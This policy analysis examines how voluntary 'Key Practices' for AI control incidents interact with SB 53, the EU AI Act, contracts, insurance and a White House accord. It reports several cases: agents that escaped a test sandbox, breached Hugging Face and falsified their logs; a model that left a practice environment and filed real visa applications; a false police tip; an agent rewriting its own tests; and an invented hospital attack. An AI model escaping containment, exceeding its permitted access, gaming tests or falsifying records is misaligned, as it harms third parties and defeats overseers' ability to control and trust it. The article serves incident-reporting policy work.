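Sending every report through a lawyer won't reliably keep it secret. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, even though a law firm had supervised the work. The court found that the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons anyway. A company can instead keep its lawyers' advice on liability separate from the factual account, and assume that others will one day read that account.

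Repairs carry less legal risk for a developer than records do. Under federal and California rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a fix made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. A developer can therefore rebuild its sandbox after a model escapes without admitting fault.

### Contracts, insurance and audits

A customer can make any of the practices binding by putting it in a contract. A bank that hires a firm to test its agents might require an allowlist and notice of any control incident within 24 hours. If the firm skipped the allowlist, the bank could claim breach of contract without having to prove what a reasonable tester would have done.

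The largest customer is the federal government. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, on protecting sensitive government information, does not bind private companies by itself. But the Pentagon's contracts require defense contractors that handle such information to follow it and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. A contractor that falsely certifies compliance to get paid can face a fraud claim. The Pentagon could also make the Key Practices a contract requirement, although it would have to make some items more specific. The allowlist in item 1.5, for example, applies only "where possible", which is hard to enforce against a contractor that says it wasn't possible.

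Insurers can ask about controls before they sell a policy, and a customer that answers wrongly can lose its coverage. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. An insurer could ask similar questions about agents, such as whether the company can stop every run with one command. Hoefer expects incident reports to give insurers a better sense of which controls reduce risk, which they would need to know before offering a discount for any of them.

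Auditors need a standard to audit against, and the Key Practices are an obvious candidate. If a company advertises that it follows the practices and an auditor finds that it doesn't, consumer protection authorities could treat the advertisement as deceptive. A company that makes no such promise avoids this risk, which unfortunately gives companies a reason not to make one.

### How California could make federal guidance binding

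California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, can make voluntary guidance enforceable in two ways. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

One way voluntary practices can become binding is through a developer's own safety framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a framework, describe in it how it incorporates national standards and best practices, and comply with it. The state doesn't choose the standards. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a developer that writes the Key Practices into its framework is legally required to follow them.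 The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and the law firm O'Melveny notes that the state's attorney general enforces it.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has claimed that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and did not do so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the claim is right, a cautious lawyer might keep a framework vague to avoid such accusations.

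The other way concerns incident reports. *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, explains that a developer may follow federal reporting standards instead of the state's own. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) first has to designate the federal document. Under the text that CounselStack reproduces, this can be just a "guidance document", if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that opts in counts as compliant while it meets the federal standards, and violates California law if it does not.

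The Key Practices would be an awkward choice for this. They cover many incidents that are far from catastrophic, and they have no severity scale, so it is hard to tell which reports would match the ones California requires. A later version that set severity levels and deadlines would be a better candidate. Federal agencies would need no new powers, because the obligation would come from California and the developer's choice to opt in.

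### Which incidents companies must report

All the laws in this table use narrower triggers than the agencies' definition of a control incident.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES, or for the 24-hour notice a suitable authority such as the police | In force |
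| New York's RAISE Act | A similar list of serious incidents | 72 hours | The state's new AI office | Enacted, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 days for cyberattacks | The same | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act |
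| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a company in a critical sector | 72 hours | CISA | Passed in 2022, final rule still pending |

The EU code is the clearest current example of a voluntary text with legal effect. Signing it gives a developer a recognized way to meet its duties under the Act. Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, lists four parts of California's definition. Unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model each count if they lead to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the Assembly's analysis describes such a risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth part, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to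 bring out that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local reports. Nobody was hurt, which rules out most of the definition. The part on deception comes closest, because some of the agents falsified their logs in a test designed to bring out hacking, not deception. But the state would still have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

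OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The event was therefore at least plausibly covered by the EU's reporting law, though it fell outside another. But even the EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with each other.

#### A control incident that nobody had to report

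Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer writes that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

This looks like a control incident, since the model left the practice environment without being told to. Anthropic reported it to the government, although it seems to fall outside every law in the table because it hurt nobody, involved no break-in and caused no serious disruption.

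#### A control incident with several legal duties

In this invented case, an agent under test escapes and breaks into a company that runs software for hospitals in Los Angeles and Munich. It copies patient records and knocks a medication system offline. A patient in Los Angeles gets the wrong dose and is badly hurt.

The developer must tell Cal OES within 15 days. If other patients are still in danger, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. From January, it would also have to report to New York within 72 hours if the new law applies to it. If it has signed the EU code, it must tell the AI Office about the cyberattack within five days.

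The victims have legal duties too. The Munich hospital generally has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority about the stolen records. The Los Angeles hospital must notify patients and the federal health department, and it may also have to report to CISA once the CIRCIA rule is final. Both hospitals need to find out whose records were copied, and the developer may have the only full log of what the agent did. So their ability to meet these duties may depend on whether the developer follows practice 8, which is voluntary.

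#### Deadlines that start at discovery

The 15-day reporting deadline in California's SB 53 runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic's model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police were notified in early October. If SB 53 had covered the event, nearly all of the delay would have come before the 15 days began. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline because it discovers few incidents. Practices 3 and 4, on monitoring, address this weakness, which a shorter reporting deadline would not fix.

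### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result. The breach had not been serious enough to report under SB 53, but a company can still be responsible under other laws for damage from an incident it did not have to report.

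Much could depend on exactly what OpenAI should have foreseen. Before Hugging Face knew who was behind the breach, it wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to KQED. California could use that as evidence that experts expected such attacks. OpenAI could answer that people had mostly forecast criminals using agents, not a developer's own test breaching another company. The warning signs OpenAI had in May and June are probably better evidence for the state.

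The Key Practices came out three months after the July breach, so OpenAI can't have ignored them at the time. California could still rely on the older guidance they cite. Most of the items on technical limits refer to version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST published in 2024, so the state could argue that limiting an agent's network access was already an established practice. OpenAI could quote the introduction to the Key Practices, where the agencies write that these incidents raise "novel considerations" for prevention. It could also point out that it had tested its sandbox before the agents escaped.

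Both arguments are reasonable, but a court may never have to choose between them, because companies and states often settle. The timing would no longer help a defendant if the incident happened in 2027, because the defendant would have had the agencies' advice and the public record from summer 2026 before it started its agents.

### The White House accord

On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

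The auditors will therefore be in place up to a month before the standards they are supposed to apply are ready. Until then, they could start from the Key Practices, which already cover much of what an auditor would want to check, including network limits and drills. It would be sensible for the new standards to build on the Key Practices too, because otherwise a developer could face two federal lists of controls, one from the White House and another from NIST, the NSA and CISA.

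Hoefer reports that a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's October disclosures by saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing a process for this. It is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), as well as agents that act on their own.

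The accord remains voluntary, and a task force's demand doesn't have the force of a statute. The companies still have reasons to comply, since several sell to the government and all would like to avoid stricter rules. Those reasons are weakest for a company that expects to gain a lot from secrecy, the kind of company for which a binding rule would matter most.

### Proposals for binding rules

The recommendations in GovAI's brief would close most of the gap between the reporting laws and the Key Practices. The brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near-misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on what data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.

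GovAI would test safe harbors, which limit the legal consequences for companies that come forward, to encourage early and candid reports. Ohio has had a similar safe harbor for data breaches since 2018. A company there can defend itself against certain lawsuits by showing that its security program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. A safe harbor for control incidents would need limits, or a developer could gain protection for a reckless test by reporting it promptly. It could, for instance, keep the contents of a near-miss report out of court but still let victims sue over actual damage.

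*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, made this request in August and also wants mandatory national standards. Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure. A month later, OpenAI called for mandatory safety documentation before training runs continue. A large company can afford such paperwork more easily than a small rival, so OpenAI's support is not purely a sacrifice. But the proposal would apply during training, where OpenAI's own trouble began in May.

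California is moving in the same direction. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the governor's order of September 18, which revives parts of SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. On November 18, two days after the state sued OpenAI, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

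*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, defends the more gradual approach behind SB 53. Under it, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. This avoids fixing rules in law before anyone knows which ones work. The report also accepts that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The summer's events support that concession, since the approach depends on evidence and the government can't learn from incidents that nobody has to report.

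*Regulating the Frontier*, by the American Enterprise Institute's John Bailey (2026), also recommends starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring frontier developers to report incidents.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would go much further at the federal level. NIST, the national laboratories and the security agencies would define hazard levels for AI, including for loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks. The proposal models its levels on those for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories, and would have them published within six months. That deadline is very short, given that the Key Practices still lack a severity score for incidents that have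 already happened.

Legislators could save time by borrowing the agencies' definitions of a control incident and a near-miss, but would first have to make them more precise. A voluntary guide can let readers decide what "significant" and "implicit" mean. If misjudging an incident costs a company $1 million, companies will want to know whether an agent that rewrites its own tests has caused a reportable incident, and the state will need an answer that holds up in court.

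They would also have to decide whose agents to cover. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that rules for the largest developers miss much of the danger. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, that adapts its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer has no safety team or outside auditor and has probably never heard of Cal OES. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting for such systems, so that people other than the developer can report incidents.
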